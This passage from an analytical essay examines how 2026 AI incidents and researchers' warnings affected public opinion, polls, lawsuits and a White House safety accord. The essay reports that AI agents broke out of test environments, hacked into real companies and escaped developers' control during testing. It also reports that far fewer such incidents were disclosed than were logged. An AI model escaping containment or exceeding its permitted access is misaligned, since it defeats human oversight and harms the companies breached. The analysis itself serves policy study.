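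Most incidents of this kind never become famous. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies and wanted companies to log every incident and let independent researchers examine the worst. Even a grave incident, like a blunder, can't affect public opinion if nobody outside the company hears about it.

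### The warnings of 2023

Governments have also acted on catastrophic risk without an incident to prompt them. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most influential researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

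Eight days later the British government announced that it would host a summit on AI safety. The statement may not have prompted the summit, because the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already discussed existential threats with the heads of the same three companies on 24 May. Sunak quoted the statement in a speech on 26 October, which is better evidence of its influence, though he also told people not to lose sleep over the risk. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models.

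The declaration was not binding, but it addressed catastrophic risk directly, unlike the official responses to consumer blunders. Neri and Cozman had found a similar pattern in tweets up to 2018, where experts' statements rather than disasters shaped how people saw AI risk.

The public was less responsive than the governments. YouGov's measure of concern about extinction was three points lower in November 2023 than in April, although the statement came out in between. Concern could have risen in June and faded by the autumn. Either way, a lasting change in public opinion does not seem to have been necessary for the warning to lead to the summit, since Sunak and his advisers could talk to the signatories directly.

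### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had trained AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Hours earlier, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), OpenAI vice president Aidan Clark had posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

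Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. This case was different, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, because two senior people still working at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and Marks wrote that developers had no reliable way to align their systems.

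Experts had given estimates like these before. As Nolan notes, machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 typically gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Hubinger had also written in February 2023 that Bing's threats might be a sign of a problem that would get worse as models grew. That argument reached mostly readers of a specialist forum, whereas news organisations around the world covered the story that included his 2026 estimate.

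Marks's job at Anthropic helps to explain the difference, but so does the summer's news, which made the warning harder to dismiss. He supported the warning by pointing out that models from several developers had recently broken out of test environments and into real companies.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk "surged" after the resignation and grew again when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement and wants such attention, but independent coverage suggests they were right about the surge. In *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, the essayist Nathan Gardels (2026) thought the companies' candour was itself the cause of alarm.

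In Politico's poll that month, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity. According to Landymore, 48% wanted a pause in development, with support at 44% among Trump voters and 58% among Kamala Harris voters. Only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings of extinction were a marketing stunt, so distrust of the companies had not led most people to dismiss their warnings.

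Coxon's resignation may not explain the two-thirds figure, because a majority had given a similar answer almost a year earlier. In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, cited in SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Some or all of the difference between the two polls could be due to wording, since "a moderate chance" is an easier claim to accept than "likely".

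### What officials cited

The four tests used for blunders (citation, speed, prior agenda and risk addressed) also work here. The table covers the main official US actions that followed the break-in.

| Action | What it cites | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from a coalition of state attorneys general | The Hugging Face break-in | Demands information from OpenAI |
| White House accord, 29 September | No incident by name in press accounts, though one clause closely fits the break-ins | Voluntary controls and audits, including for biological and chemical risks |
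| Federal Trade Commission subpoenas, confirmed in mid-October | Reportedly asks for documents on safety incidents | Investigates possible consumer protection violations |
| California's lawsuit, 16 November | The Hugging Face break-in | Seeks court orders and penalties against OpenAI |

California's lawsuit has the clearest link to an incident. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state began investigating after the attack, and that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. He argues that OpenAI misled people about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, a claim that usually concerns dangers to a whole community. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major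 AI lab has identified.

Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI change how it develops and tests AI, a much broader remedy than a certificate about invented citations. The financial penalty is more ordinary, since California's unfair competition law allows $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. Even 1,000 violations by each of the two defendants would cost OpenAI only $5 million.

The attorneys general also show how an amplification station can change a signal. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition says OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. But the model responsible for most of the attack was an internal one that OpenAI was still testing. Most readers would take "released" to suggest a product anyone could use, which makes the event sound more like a consumer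 failure than it was.

The White House accord is harder to link to particular incidents. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September. Companies that train the most advanced models agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. They should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects that wording with recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This connection is a reporter's interpretation rather than a citation in the accord, but it is convincing because the clause describes almost exactly what those companies had disclosed.

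The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in and three weeks after Coxon resigned, so either event could have prompted it. But testing of advanced models was already on the White House's agenda in May, before both events, when Trump postponed an order on it. Public opinion may have mattered too. At the signing, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

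The White House's accord with AI companies imposes no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Others wanted much more. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that recent legislative efforts aim to suspend AI progress until federal oversight exists.

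The Federal Trade Commission's investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Privacy has little to do with the break-in or human extinction, so the subpoenas look like part of a wider consumer protection inquiry.

Officials cited an incident outright in two of the four actions, asked about incidents in one and seem to allude to them in the other. They are not known to have cited Coxon or the other September warnings in any of the four. This may be because lawyers and regulators need an event to act on. A prosecutor can sue over a break-in, for example, but not over an estimate that humanity has a 10% chance of dying. The warnings could still have affected how urgently officials acted without appearing in any document.

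### Why the causes are hard to separate

Ideally, a researcher would compare a year with only incidents to a year with only warnings, but in 2026 the two reinforced each other while AI was also improving quickly. In the week Coxon resigned, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. Someone who became more worried that week may have been reacting to the resignation, the breakthrough, or the break-in that both stories brought back to mind.

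Better polling would solve part of the problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so it is an unusually good baseline. Surveying the same people again in August would have measured opinion after the incident but before the September resignations. Rutgers University polled Americans in August and found that 30% were angry about AI, up from 19%, but its earlier figure dates from late 2024, so the rise covers nearly two years of news.

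The autumn polls came after all of these events. Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held that view. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said neither the administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough. A Chapman University survey, described in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), found that Americans feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than climate change. These polls show that the public was anxious but don't identify the cause, and the Chapman result isn't about extinction.

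Some of the overlap would remain even with perfect data, because C and U multiply. In an invented example, a person starts with C at 0.5 and U at 0.2, for a perceived risk of 0.10. News of a breakthrough raises C to 0.6, and news of a break-in raises U to 0.25. Her perceived risk is now 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, an increase of 0.05. The breakthrough alone would have added 0.02 and the break-in alone 0.025. The remaining 0.005 comes from the two together, so it can't be credited to either one. The actual break-in would have raised C as well, because it showed what AI agents could do.

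### Whether blunders prepared the ground

By the summer of 2026, most Americans had been hearing about chatbot blunders for more than three years. The blunders could have made people more willing to believe that OpenAI had lost control of its agents, because they already thought of AI companies as careless. But the blunders could also have made the story harder to believe, since hundreds of chatbots organising an attack might sound absurd after years of jokes about glue and car washes.

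No study has tested either idea directly. The experiments by Longoni and colleagues partly support the first, since people who think algorithms are all alike expect one system's failure to recur in others. But their participants read about a single failure and responded immediately. Nobody has measured whether a silly failure still affects how people judge a serious one a year or two later.

The driverless-car polls are slight evidence against the second idea, because fear rose after Herzberg's death even though reports of minor crashes had appeared before it. The Politico poll is also evidence against it. If blunders had taught Americans to laugh at AI, they should have been more dismissive that September than they were. But the pollsters did not ask people which earlier failures they had heard of. Those who knew most about the blunders might have been the most sceptical of the warnings,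 and national totals would not show this.

Research on false alarms gives a possible reason to expect a slow response. Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false. The comparison fits expert warnings better than consumer blunders, because a blunder such as the advice to put glue on pizza is not a failed prediction of disaster. People who heard warnings of extinction in 2023 and saw nothing happen might have paid less attention in 2026. If so, the effect was not enough to prevent the surge of attention that September.

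There is better evidence that consumer harms prepared state lawyers to respond to the break-in. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, before the break-in. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. Bonta's later argument that OpenAI misled people about safety is similar, though it concerns runaway agents. State lawyers had thus begun to treat AI safety as a question of honesty toward consumers before an incident gave them reason to apply that idea to loss of control. Florida's case, however, concerned alleged harm to users, not the harmless mistakes that people share for a laugh.

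A researcher could test the effect on the public by having some people read about several comic AI blunders and others read unrelated funny stories. A week later, both groups would read the same account of the break-in and say whether they believed it, how serious they thought it was, and whether they expected worse. If the first group found the account harder to believe, the blunder stories would have made people slower to take a real loss of control seriously.
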